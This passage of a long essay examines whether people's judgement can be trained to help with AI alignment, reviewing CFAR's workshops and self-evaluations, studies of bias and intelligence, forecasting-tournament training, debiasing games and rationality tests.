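| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working-memory training, against active controls | 0.00 | 0 | Small number of comparisons |
| n-back training, by the estimate of Jaeggi and colleagues | 0.24 | 3.6 | Includes studies with untrained controls |
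| Modafinil | 0.12 | 1.8 | Temporary |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 3.2 | Temporary, and may impair complex reasoning |
| One more year of school | 0.08 to 0.35 | 1.2 to 5.2 | Measured mostly in children and teenagers |

For a healthy adult, the largest gain with any serious support is therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the best-controlled training studies suggest that even this is too high. Benson-Tilsen's threshold for a strong method, 2.5 standard deviations, is ten times as large. His target is seven standard deviations above the mean, and a researcher with an IQ of 160 who gained the full 3.6 points would still be about 41 points short of it. Taking the course another dozen times would not close the gap, since the teenagers who trained for two years gained nothing measurable from persisting.

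## The Center for Applied Rationality, 2012 to 2026

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tried to teach people to make better use of the mental capacity they have, whereas memory games and stimulants are meant to increase that capacity. CFAR is the main organized attempt so far to make people saner partly to reduce AI risk. It has taught well over a thousand people, so its record is probably the best evidence on whether classes and practice can produce the kind of thinker Yudkowsky hopes for.

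The idea came from Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, most of which he wrote between 2006 and 2009. He compared clear thinking to a martial art. Almost anyone can learn to punch from a good teacher, and he thought people could train their minds similarly, although no school taught them how. He also saw that such schools could go wrong as psychotherapy had, where new schools kept appearing without evidence that any of them worked better than the rest. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, recalls two of his safeguards in *Comment reply* (2022), her account of why CFAR did not get further. People should learn rationality for the sake of something else they care about, and its teachers should have serious work outside teaching.

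Salamon began working on AI risk in 2008, when she estimates that about twenty people were doing the work of five full-time staff. She devoted herself to CFAR from 2012 at Yudkowsky's suggestion, as she explains in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025). The other founders were Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch, according to Wikipedia's article *Center for Applied Rationality*.

Salamon believed people found it hard to take AI risk seriously because of gaps in their general ability to reason. If so, CFAR could help by teaching them to think better about everything, without pressing any particular conclusion. Around the end of 2015, CFAR wrote that the world arguably did not yet contain people of the calibre it was aiming for. Yudkowsky later made a similar case for augmentation, but CFAR hoped to produce such people with classes.

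According to Salamon, a large majority of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* also records funding in July 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies.

### What happened at a workshop

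A standard workshop lasted four and a half days. About 25 guests stayed in a large house with the instructors and volunteers, took classes together and talked late into the evening. The workshop cost $3,900 between 2012 and 2020, according to Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). CFAR ran about sixty retreats of this length or longer in those years. Attendance at these retreats totalled about 1,900, counting people again each time they came back.

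According to CFAR's *Sample Schedule*, the instructors explained on the first evening that they wanted people to use quick intuitions as well as careful reasoning, and not to become like Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*. Participants then wrote a "bugs list" of things in their lives they wanted to fix, from a messy desk to an unhappy career, and spent the following days trying techniques on them.

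One of the simplest techniques is the trigger-action plan. A participant chooses a specific event and a specific response, such as "when I sit down at my desk, I will open the document I am avoiding". She imagines the event in detail, rehearses the response a few times and checks later whether it has become automatic. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that the plans improved goal attainment by an average of 0.65 standard deviations.

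A trigger-action plan could serve as a low-tech version of Yudkowsky's light. Someone might decide that whenever she feels an urge to dismiss a criticism, she will restate it in her own words before answering. But she has to notice the urge herself, and people usually don't notice when they are rationalizing. The good results for trigger-action plans mostly concern goals such as exercising more, where the trigger is easy to recognize.

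Participants use another technique, murphyjitsu (named after Murphy's law), to find weak points in a plan. The participant imagines that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed, and asks herself how surprised she is. If she is not very surprised, she works out what probably went wrong, changes the plan to prevent it and imagines the failure again. She stops when failure would shock her. The method relies on her gut expectations being better informed than her plan, which is often true of everyday projects. It would be less useful for alignment, because nobody has the experience needed to form reliable gut expectations about superintelligence.

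Internal double crux is more ambitious. It grew out of double crux, an exercise in which two people who disagree look for a smaller question that would change both their minds about the larger one, and discuss that instead. In the internal version, one person plays both parts. For example, a participant might accept the arguments that AI is dangerous yet live as though it were not. He argues each side in turn, often on paper, and each time has to look for something true in what he said for the other side. He continues until he reaches a view he accepts both on reflection and intuitively.

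Salamon based this partly on how mathematicians read textbooks. Readers may agree that a proof is valid without seeing why the theorem has to be true, so they keep arguing with themselves until it seems obvious. She took many people through a 90-minute session of internal double crux about AI risk.

All of these methods are behavioural. In her accounts of CFAR's history, Salamon describes classes, conversations and exercises in pairs, but doesn't mention brain scans or neurofeedback. No known record shows that CFAR or the people around it built a neuroscience-based version. Yudkowsky's own circle had apparently never tried the MRI training he suggested to Patel in 2023.

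### What CFAR measured

CFAR ran one randomized trial of its workshops. In 2012 it randomly chose which of a group of applicants to admit to its first workshops, leaving 15 participants and a control group of 17. A year later it reported no visible rise in the participants' income, happiness or exercise, though they scored higher on short measures of emotional stability and of belief in their own ability to succeed. The trial was too small to detect modest effects, and CFAR measured so many outcomes that a few could easily have improved by chance. The staff put off writing up the full results because they thought them uninformative, and later called the delay a mistake.

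For its next study, CFAR surveyed people about a week before their workshop and again about a year later. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys reports the results for people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 also took the second. Their average age was about 27. The table shows some of the changes, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Change (SD) | Statistically significant? |
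| --- | --- | --- |
| Good habits when working on projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people find a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Correct answer to a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about biases, faults and plans | 0.02 | No |
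| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | No |

The puzzle is the only item in the table that tested people's thinking, since all the others asked them to describe themselves. In the puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, who is looking at George. Jack is married and George is single, but people aren't told whether Anne is married. They are asked whether a married person is looking at a single one. The answer is yes, though most people say it is impossible to tell. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is single. If she is single, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

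Before the workshop, 34 per cent of those asked got this right, and a year later 43 per cent did. Keys had put the question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody could benefit from seeing it twice, but this left only about 60 people in each group. It would take about 450 in each to show reliably that a rise of this size was more than luck. The survey also tested for three well-known biases, but the participants as a group showed no clear sign of them even before the workshop. CFAR's main study of its own work therefore left open whether anyone had become better at reasoning. Keys says the study did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs or their impact on the world, although CFAR cared about both.

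The improvements in the other answers are hard to interpret. Murphyjitsu teaches people to think in advance about obstacles to their plans, and the question about how often they do this showed the largest rise of the four about project habits, 0.48 standard deviations. Participants may have started doing this more, or they may just have learned that CFAR approves of it. Keys advises putting less weight on results where the workshop may have taught people which answer sounds better.

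He is less worried about two other explanations. People who had enjoyed the workshop might have been more willing to fill in the second survey, but even if nobody who skipped it had changed at all, the effects would still be about 69 per cent of the reported size, so the 0.45 for project habits would become 0.31. The participants are also unlikely to have improved simply by maturing. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at their age, but it rose by 0.24 in the study, and people who waited 15 months for the second survey had not improved more than those who waited six.

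It is harder to rule out that people signed up when they felt stuck and would have recovered anyway. Keys asked five colleagues whether guests tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives. The colleagues were unsure and disagreed, but on average leaned very slightly towards a high point.

A control group would have settled this better than a staff poll. CFAR decided against one because it would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year. That would have been difficult, but manageable for an organization that ran sixty retreats. Detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations takes about 80 people in each group, and four workshops would have been enough to train the treatment group. *Why CFAR?* (2013), a fundraising appeal, does, however, list research on particular techniques and on long-term results among CFAR's goals for 2014.

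Such a trial should also separate the effect of the classes from the effect of meeting people. Participants made friends at the workshops, and some found partners. The share in a romantic relationship rose from 58 to 67 per cent between the two surveys. Keys counts such benefits as effects of the workshop, which is fair if the question is whether to attend one. To learn whether the techniques made a difference, researchers would have to compare participants with people who spent the same few days at a social gathering without classes.

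CFAR is not unusual in lacking a trial like this. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* looked at 17 programmes that train people for careers in AI safety, and none had published results for any comparison group.

Participants' accounts vary widely. *CFAR Retrospective*, by a man who attended in January 2020, gives his guess that he had become about 1.8 times better at achieving his goals and credits CFAR with roughly half of the gain. It also quotes another participant who thought the workshop had improved several of his skills only marginally. Both were glad they went. Neither estimate is much evidence about reasoning, and Redick's trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be.

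### Why no accepted test emerged

In 2009 Yudkowsky described three standards that a test of rationality might meet. The lowest standard is that the test stops a bad school of rationality from passing for a good one. The middle standard is that researchers can use it to compare groups of students and find out which lessons work. The highest is that it still works when people have strong reasons to cheat, so that an employer could rely on it. CFAR did not reach the middle standard, and the alignment plan needs the highest, because somebody has to decide whom to trust with the design of a superintelligence.

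In the discussion *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a reader suggested using Raven's Matrices, a well-known set of matrix puzzles, as a metric. The reply was that these measure fluid intelligence, which CFAR's classes didn't aim to raise. That reasoning is sound, but it also means that CFAR was never trying to raise intelligence in the sense Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

Questions about biases seem to be a better test, but familiarity easily spoils them. Anyone who has seen the Jack and Anne puzzle can answer it again without reasoning any better, and people who enjoy reading about biases have usually seen the famous examples. In 2012, 46 per cent of the LessWrong readers who took the site's annual survey solved the puzzle, compared with 14 per cent of participants in the original research. In 2016 the psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues published a much broader test of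 rational thinking. One person close to CFAR guessed in 2022 that hardly anyone there had read it, and knew of no sustained effort by CFAR to develop a test of its own.

Before the 2012 workshops, CFAR also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored their answers for clear thinking. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR dropped the method. Others have suggested that participants rate one another for qualities such as open-mindedness. That would at least make progress visible, but it would reward people for seeming open-minded.

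Real achievements, such as a successful career, are harder to fake, but they are slow to appear and depend on luck, contacts and talent as well as judgement. CFAR hoped to make people better at solving problems like alignment, where achievement can't serve as a test at all because nobody agrees on what counts as progress.

### Salamon's diagnosis

In *Comment reply*, Salamon begins her explanation of what went wrong with this lack of feedback. She calls this explanation personal guesswork and says that others at CFAR see things differently. In her account, staff kept a class if they found it convincing, if students liked it and seemed changed by it, and if the staff liked the changes. They paid too little attention to whether it helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the classroom. *Applied Rationality Workshops*, on CFAR's website, describes much the same process with approval: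 staff "grow" their workshops by watching people closely as they try a technique and revising whatever does not seem useful.

Checking a technique against a real problem is slow, and the answer may be disappointing. An instructor who skips the check can produce three appealing classes in the time a colleague takes to test one, and students will enjoy the appealing classes more. Over the years, such classes tend to fill the timetable, even if nobody is dishonest. Salamon compares this to "guessing the student's password", a twist on "guessing the teacher's password", Yudkowsky's phrase for a pupil who gives the answer that pleases the teacher without understanding it.

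She had hoped that the guests' own goals would keep the classes focused on what worked, since people came to do better in their careers, studies and relationships. But she now thinks that in many parts of life the quickest way to feel successful is to influence other people or oneself, so a technique that makes someone more persuasive or confident will seem to work. Goals such as proving a theorem or getting a program to run are better tests, because persuasion and confidence don't make a proof valid or a program run, but fewer guests had goals like these.

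Mixed motives made matters worse. Guests wanted to belong to an impressive group, and instructors wanted influence. Anyone who changes how they think also changes the faculty they would need to notice a mistake. Salamon mentions adults who decided as children never to be angry, because they had an angry parent, and only lost touch with their anger. Someone who has a motive to believe a change was good can easily miss this kind of harm.

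Caring about AI risk gave CFAR the outside purpose that Yudkowsky had recommended. This should have helped, because nobody can survive a real danger by only appearing to think well. But CFAR would have had to wait years to learn whether a technique had made anyone better at alignment research, while it could see within days whether the technique had persuaded people to take AI risk seriously, consider a career in it or trust MIRI. Salamon says this quick feedback shaped which techniques she liked and taught, even though she sincerely told herself that she was helping people to think, not persuading them of anything.

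Her main example is internal double crux. She featured it prominently in the workshops on AI largely because it so often persuaded people that the risk was real. She now suspects that it often let the more articulate part of a person out-argue the rest, even when it was wrong.

Salamon describes a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. Part of him evidently did not want to go back. After a session of internal double crux with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried. He returned to AI safety work and burnt out badly again about a year later. Salamon says several similar cases led her to think that people often used the technique to convince themselves of things they already wanted to believe.

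If she is right, one of CFAR's main techniques for honest thinking sometimes helped people rationalize. An fMRI alarm has a similar problem, because trainees may learn to silence the signal without reasoning any better. At CFAR, the signal was inner conflict, and people could end it by overruling their doubts.

The evidence for this is only a handful of anecdotes from someone who had changed her mind about the project. Bob might have gone back to work and burnt out even without CFAR's influence. The account puzzled one former participant, who remembered instructors explicitly warning against letting one side overpower the other. Both could be true, since people under pressure do not always follow instructions. Salamon's broader argument is more convincing than any single case because it explains why CFAR would not have noticed such a failure. Nobody checked a year later whether people's conclusions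 had been right.

The teachers also felt a need to impress people. Between 2018 and 2020 CFAR ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, partly to recruit for MIRI. MIRI's research was secret, so Salamon wanted the guests to judge the organization by how well its people thought. To make a good impression, she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks and often withheld opinions that might look foolish or contradict MIRI's. She now thinks this got in the way of real conversation.

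The programmes CFAR ran to help with MIRI's research were exceptions. Participants had real technical problems to work on, and Salamon found the results fruitful. One class adapted Focusing, a method devised by the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, in which people attend to a vague feeling until they find words that fit it. Researchers used it to work out what was bothering them about a problem. In a comment on *What’s going on at CFAR?*, Salamon says that it helped Edward Kmett to a small breakthrough on something that had held him up for a while. This is weak evidence, but it is the right kind, because people who never attended the class can check a technical result.

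### The case that it got quite far

Several people who knew CFAR well thought Salamon was too hard on it. One worried that readers would reduce her post to "how CFAR failed", when he thought CFAR had got quite far. He credited it with a workshop balanced enough to be good for most people, which he considered difficult because human faults often cancel out. For example, people tend to underestimate how long a project will take, which makes them too eager to start long projects, but they also tend to care too little about rewards in the distant future, which makes them too reluctant. A course that corrected only the first fault might leave them worse off.

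Others said that CFAR had permanently increased their sense that they could change their lives. One compared it to fertilizer, which helps many things grow without determining what they will be. Salamon counts among its successes that some guests moved to California to work at MIRI and others helped found the Future of Life Institute. She also counts that many people made lasting friends at a workshop for the first time since college, and that terms such as "double crux" spread widely among people who work on AI safety.

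Some defenders blamed CFAR's surroundings. AI safety offers even less feedback than teaching rationality does, so combining the two left CFAR with very little to learn from. The San Francisco Bay Area is also full of people who are good at raising money and spreading ideas. One commenter thought the area therefore badly needed rationality teaching but was a poor place to develop it. Salamon replied that alignment research and rationality research could still help each other if people kept their motives clean, because both are about getting a mind to pursue the truth.

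People also disagreed about what CFAR had been for. Yudkowsky's readers often talked of "raising the sanity waterline", which meant improving the general level of good sense in society, and many assumed that this was CFAR's mission. Salamon said it had mostly aimed at fairly small groups of people who might do a lot of good, for instance in AI safety. The main exception was Julia Galef's popular book *The Scout Mindset* (2021), which Galef began while working there. Others replied that many, possibly most, people who had heard of CFAR would have got this wrong, and cited a 2015 comment in which a donor wrote "Let's raise that sanity waterline!" Salamon accepted that CFAR should have been clearer. She did not think the vagueness was an accident, because people had liked CFAR more, and given it more money, when it sounded as though it would do everything.

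The narrower aim is closer to the alignment plan, which also depends on a small number of exceptional people. Under this aim, CFAR's lack of public reach does not matter, but its training has to do much more for each person. Even CFAR's supporters claim little by that standard, describing people who gained confidence, friends, better habits or a new career. Salamon said in 2025 that the curriculum was fairly good but "didn’t feedback its way to superpowers". Leverage Research hoped for a similar feedback loop and did not get one either.

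CFAR helped the field of alignment by bringing people into it, but recruiting people doesn't require improving their judgement. If Yudkowsky is right that today's researchers can't tell good alignment work from bad, adding more of them will not solve the problem.

### The pause and the relaunch

CFAR stopped its regular workshops in 2020, when the pandemic made them impossible. Salamon had also lost confidence in how she had been running things. According to CFAR's own chronology, its only standard workshops in the next few years were four free ones in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. It tried out a small workshop at a summer camp in June 2025, then held full ones in California that November and in Texas in January 2026.

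About two thirds of the material in the new workshops is old, including trigger-action plans. The newer classes cover topics such as taking pride in good work, finding the energy for hard tasks and keeping a log of times when one's own behaviour was surprising. In an exercise called Questing, one person works on anything they like for about ten minutes while a partner helps as directed, and then they swap. Guests at the November workshop rated it above every other activity. The workshop now costs $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income, and anyone who decides two weeks later that it was not worth it can ask for a refund. Refund requests give CFAR an honest measure of satisfaction, but a person who has become better at rationalizing is unlikely to make one.

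All of CFAR's instructors now work very part-time. Previously, many instructors worked more than sixty hours a week and depended on CFAR for their livelihoods and sense of purpose, which made it hard for anyone to ask whether it should close. Salamon admits in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that Yudkowsky had recommended mixing the teaching with other work and that she hadn't believed him. Working part-time should also bring in more outside feedback, since the instructors spend most of their week doing something else.

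Salamon also writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that CFAR no longer plans its work around AI outcomes, recruits for AI safety or asks anyone to make sacrifices for that cause. She now describes it as a community of people who enjoy exploring questions about truth, motivation and what is worth doing. This change removes the incentive she blames for distorting the classes. It also means the main organization that tried to make people saner to reduce AI risk has given up that aim.

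Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who left in 2019, did not welcome the return, and wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said that some staff had often put their own agendas, not always stated, ahead of guests' interests. By his account this caused no problem for more than 95 per cent of people, but he did not trust assurances that it would not happen again. Salamon denied that staff had neglected their duty of care, and said that she had generally told guests about any agenda that concerned them, such as recruitment. Another former staff member agreed with her, though he recalled that it could feel callous to have deep personal conversations with guests and then, in a staff meeting, rule them out for MIRI fairly quickly.

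There is some medical risk too. Salamon knows of two people, out of about 1,800, who had a full manic or psychotic episode during a workshop or soon after it. One had taken cannabis there. She also knows of a third person who had such an episode after signing up but before attending. Three cases are too few to show whether the workshops raise the risk, but CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend.

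At the end of 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for four months, and hoped to raise $200,000 in donations to last comfortably through 2026. The November workshop had lost about $28,400. Salamon said that if the new approach could not cover its costs, she would close CFAR rather than return to the old one. She had set aside about $25,000 to develop new classes in 2026, which would not pay for a serious controlled trial. She also noted that randomized trials had not confirmed most of what CFAR teaches.

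CFAR was still running in late 2026, on a smaller scale than planned. Salamon had expected about four workshops that year. A June notice, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, reports only two workshops in the new style by then, including the one in November 2025, and announces another in California from 30 September to 4 October. Kingsley and pregreene's *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (December 2026) invites applications for the next one, in March 2027, and describes it as something like a small convention for people whose hobby is rationality.

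## Training in judgement and forecasting

CFAR never settled on a way to tell whether its students reasoned better. Other researchers have trained people's judgement and then scored their answers to problems with known solutions, or their predictions once the outcomes were known. These trials are the best evidence on whether people can become wiser without becoming smarter. Training judgement separately would matter less if intelligence protected people against their own biases, because raising intelligence would then improve their judgement too.

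### Whether intelligence protects against bias

Most people think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several common biases to 482 students and asked how prone they and the average student were to each. Students with better college-admission scores tended to have larger blind spots. The New Yorker covered the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". The LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the paper did not find that clever people are more biased, and that it noted earlier studies had found the opposite for most biases.

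Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, repeated the comparison with 1,057 people, using a short intelligence test instead of self-reported exam results. Abler people again had larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.20, so ability accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in blind spots. In the second of their two experiments, abler people were less prone to three of the six biases tested, including belief bias, which is accepting a bad argument because one likes its conclusion. They were no less prone to self-serving bias, which is taking credit for successes and blaming failures on something else. The team suspects that the blind spot is partly an artefact of the questionnaire. People read that a bias is common before they answer a question about the average person, so many may just be repeating what they have read.

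Scientists have the same blind spot. Those surveyed for *Biases in ecological research* thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones. Experience had evidently not made the senior scientists humbler, though they may really have been more careful, since the survey measured only opinions.

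Rationalization is more directly at stake when people read evidence about something they care about. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. For some, it concerned a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
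| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column and had to work out that the cream did harm. Anyone who looked only at the biggest number, 223, would wrongly conclude that the cream worked. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the correct answer suited Democrats in some versions and Republicans in others. Overall, 59 per cent of people got the answer wrong, which is worse than guessing.

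People with strong number skills did much better than others on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. Among people with strong number skills, those whose politics it suited were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer than those whose politics it didn't. Among people with weak number skills, the gap was 25 points. Kahan suggests that numerate people accepted the tempting answer if they liked it and did the arithmetic if they didn't. If this is right, smarter people would be better at defending what they already believe, and augmentation might make rationalization worse.

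The finding has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan's research group disputed some of the failures, questioning on its blog whether one was a convincing replication (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017), and Kahan has argued that small, unrepresentative samples can miss the effect. Stagnaro's team therefore tested 2,355 people from a representative American panel on gun control and four other divisive topics, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. People were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but this gap was the same for people with strong and weak number skills. On gun control alone, the gap was, if anything,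 smaller for people with strong number skills.

In *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, McKenna and Dunning (2024) got much the same result with 2,799 people. They also found that people who reached a correct and welcome conclusion often had the wrong reasons for it. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

Some of what looks like bias may be reasonable. Someone with good reason to think gun bans fail should be suspicious of a single table that suggests they work. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, found no sign of Kahan's effect when they grouped 1,000 people by political identity, but found it when they grouped them by their prior beliefs about guns. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat separating motives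 from other causes of bias as an open problem. In Stagnaro's data, allowing for prior beliefs reduced the political gap only from 9 points to 8, so prior beliefs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The evidence better supports the view that intelligence helps people find the right answer but does little to reduce their bias toward the answer they want. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, people who did better on tests of thinking held fewer false beliefs about the disease, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.46. Yet Stanovich (2013) reports that myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's own side, has very little relation to intelligence. This weakens the hope that people smarter than von Neumann would notice themselves rationalizing, though none of these studies included anyone that intelligent.

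Evidence from politics may also overstate the problem for alignment researchers. Kahan points out that a citizen's opinion on gun control has no effect on crime, but he can lose friends over it. Alignment researchers have a stronger reason to be right, though they too have colleagues and funders who favour particular approaches.

### What an hour of forecasting training does

The largest trials of judgement came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams recruited volunteers to estimate the probability of events, such as a certain leader losing office by a certain date. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting tournaments* how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its members trained volunteers, put them in teams, picked out the best forecasters and combined predictions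 with an algorithm.

The tournament used the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. Suppose someone gives a 75 per cent chance that a president will resign this year, and therefore a 25 per cent chance that he will not. If he resigns, the first figure should have been 1 and the second 0. Each was wrong by 0.25, and squaring and adding the errors gives 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster gets the best average score by reporting what she really believes. If events like this one happen 75 per cent of the time, she does worse by exaggerating or by hedging:

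| Chance she reports | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The project randomly chose which volunteers to train. The course taught them to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. To predict whether a government will fall within six months, for example, a forecaster would first find out how often such governments fall in that time, then consider what is special about this one. The course also warned of common biases and advised people to average estimates when they had several, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues' report on the project's first two years.

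*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed all four years. The training took less than an hour, and the trained groups' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of the untrained groups. A forecaster who always says 75 per cent and is right 75 per cent of the time has an average Brier score of 0.375. A 10 per cent improvement would make her as good as someone who says 78 or 79 per cent and is right that often.

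That is a small gain, but it is impressive for an hour's work. People made the predictions over many months, on subjects from elections to wars, and their answers were checked against what happened. The untrained forecasters took no substitute course, so the trained ones might have tried harder because they expected to do well. This is less of a worry than with dual n-back, because extra effort would have to last for months to affect a forecasting record. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the training a rare exception among attempts to improve decisions by teaching people to overcome their biases. Chang and colleagues could not say which parts of the course made the difference.

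Other organizations have adopted the idea, including Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a game that Open Philanthropy commissioned to train its staff in calibration, which means, for example, being right 80 per cent of the time when 80 per cent sure.

Selecting good forecasters also worked. Each year the project put the top 2 per cent together in teams of "superforecasters". Mellers (2015) reports in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that they kept their lead two years running, even though some must have been lucky in their first year and would be expected to slip back towards the average. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the typical superforecaster above about 80 per cent of the population on intelligence tests, an IQ of roughly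 113. Intelligence helped, but *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that accuracy also correlated with open-mindedness, political knowledge, time spent thinking and how often people updated their forecasts.

So it is possible to find people with unusually good judgement of one kind without making anybody smarter, and this is far faster than breeding or gene-editing people to have it. It doesn't follow that they would judge alignment research any better.

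### Games and videos against bias

IARPA also paid for computer games meant to reduce bias in intelligence analysts. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and his colleagues reported two experiments in which people either played one of these games or watched a half-hour video. Players made judgements as part of a detective story and then saw where they had gone wrong. Together, the experiments covered six biases, including the bias blind spot and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks).

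Immediately afterwards, scores on tests of these biases had fallen by at least 32 per cent among people who played a game and at least 19 per cent among those who watched a video. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24 per cent for the games and 19 per cent for the videos. The researchers described the effects as medium to large, and they lasted longer than most people would expect from a single session. The games probably did better because they gave players practice and personal feedback.

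The tests covered the same biases that the training had just explained, but with different examples. People might therefore have learned to recognize a type of question. They might also have learned that a modest answer to "Are you less biased than others?" earns a better score.

In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge dealt with part of this problem by hiding the test. They gave one of the games to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. In their ordinary coursework, the students also had to decide whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day after a series of engine failures. The case is based on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The file shows the temperature on the days when the engine failed, and no pattern is obvious. A student who asks about the races without failures finds that they all took place in warmer weather,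 and that racing in the cold is very dangerous.

Some students played the game before they met the case and others afterwards. Those who had already played were less likely to choose to race, by roughly a fifth or more, and their written answers suggested that they had looked harder for evidence against racing. This is good evidence of transfer, because nobody had told them that the case was connected to bias. But who played first depended on timetables rather than random assignment, and the test was a single decision within weeks of the training. The case also had a right answer, which the students could work out from the file using statistical skills they already had.

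It may be easier to present evidence more clearly than to train people to interpret it. Yu and Opfer also displayed their invented results as shaded lines of equal length, which let people compare the proportions at a glance. Accuracy was 75 per cent higher than with tables, whether or not the answer suited people's politics. Alignment researchers would also benefit from clearer evidence, but someone must first know which comparison to show.

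### Stanovich's rationality test

An organization that wanted to select or train people for sound judgement would need a general test of it. Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests leave out much of what we mean by good thinking. In *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), he, West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 parts and takes about three hours. It covers reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, overconfidence, and knowledge that helps with practical decisions, such as how interest on a loan works. It deducts points for superstition and belief in conspiracy theories.

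The test's main weakness for this purpose is that it overlaps with the intelligence tests it was meant to supplement. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie, reviewing the book, noted a correlation of about 0.7 between the test's total score and intelligence. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.54 between the two in 331 people, using a different set of tests. A correlation of 0.54 means that intelligence accounts for only about 30 per cent of the differences in rationality, so people may be able to improve their reasoning without becoming more intelligent. But the parts of good judgement that matter most for the alignment plan may be the hardest to test. Myside bias, for example, depends on what a person cares about, so a question that triggers it in one researcher may not trigger it in another.

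Stanovich's test could meet the middle of Yudkowsky's three standards, because researchers could use it to compare groups of students who don't much care how they score. It would not work on ambitious applicants, who could buy the book and learn what the questions test.

### How alignment research differs

Tournament questions come with deadlines and rules for deciding the answers. Each forecaster answers dozens of them, so luck tends to even out and consistent overconfidence soon shows in the scores. Alignment researchers have to choose their own questions and may never learn the answers. The question they most need to get right, whether a particular superintelligence is safe to switch on, will arise only once. Someone who says 90 per cent and turns out to be right gets an excellent Brier score of 0.02, but nobody can tell from a single score whether the forecaster had good judgement or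 was lucky.

Forecasting also gets much harder further into the future. Tetlock and Gardner write that experts in Tetlock's earlier research did little better than chance on events five years away. In 2022 Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together to discuss risks to humanity up to 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but their estimates barely converged.

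In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts whose dates had passed. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and their accuracy did not indicate which view of the long-term risks deserved more trust. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had expected it to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it did so in July 2025. Evidently, people who forecast elections and wars well can still misjudge a technology that is changing quickly.

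### What a fair test would need

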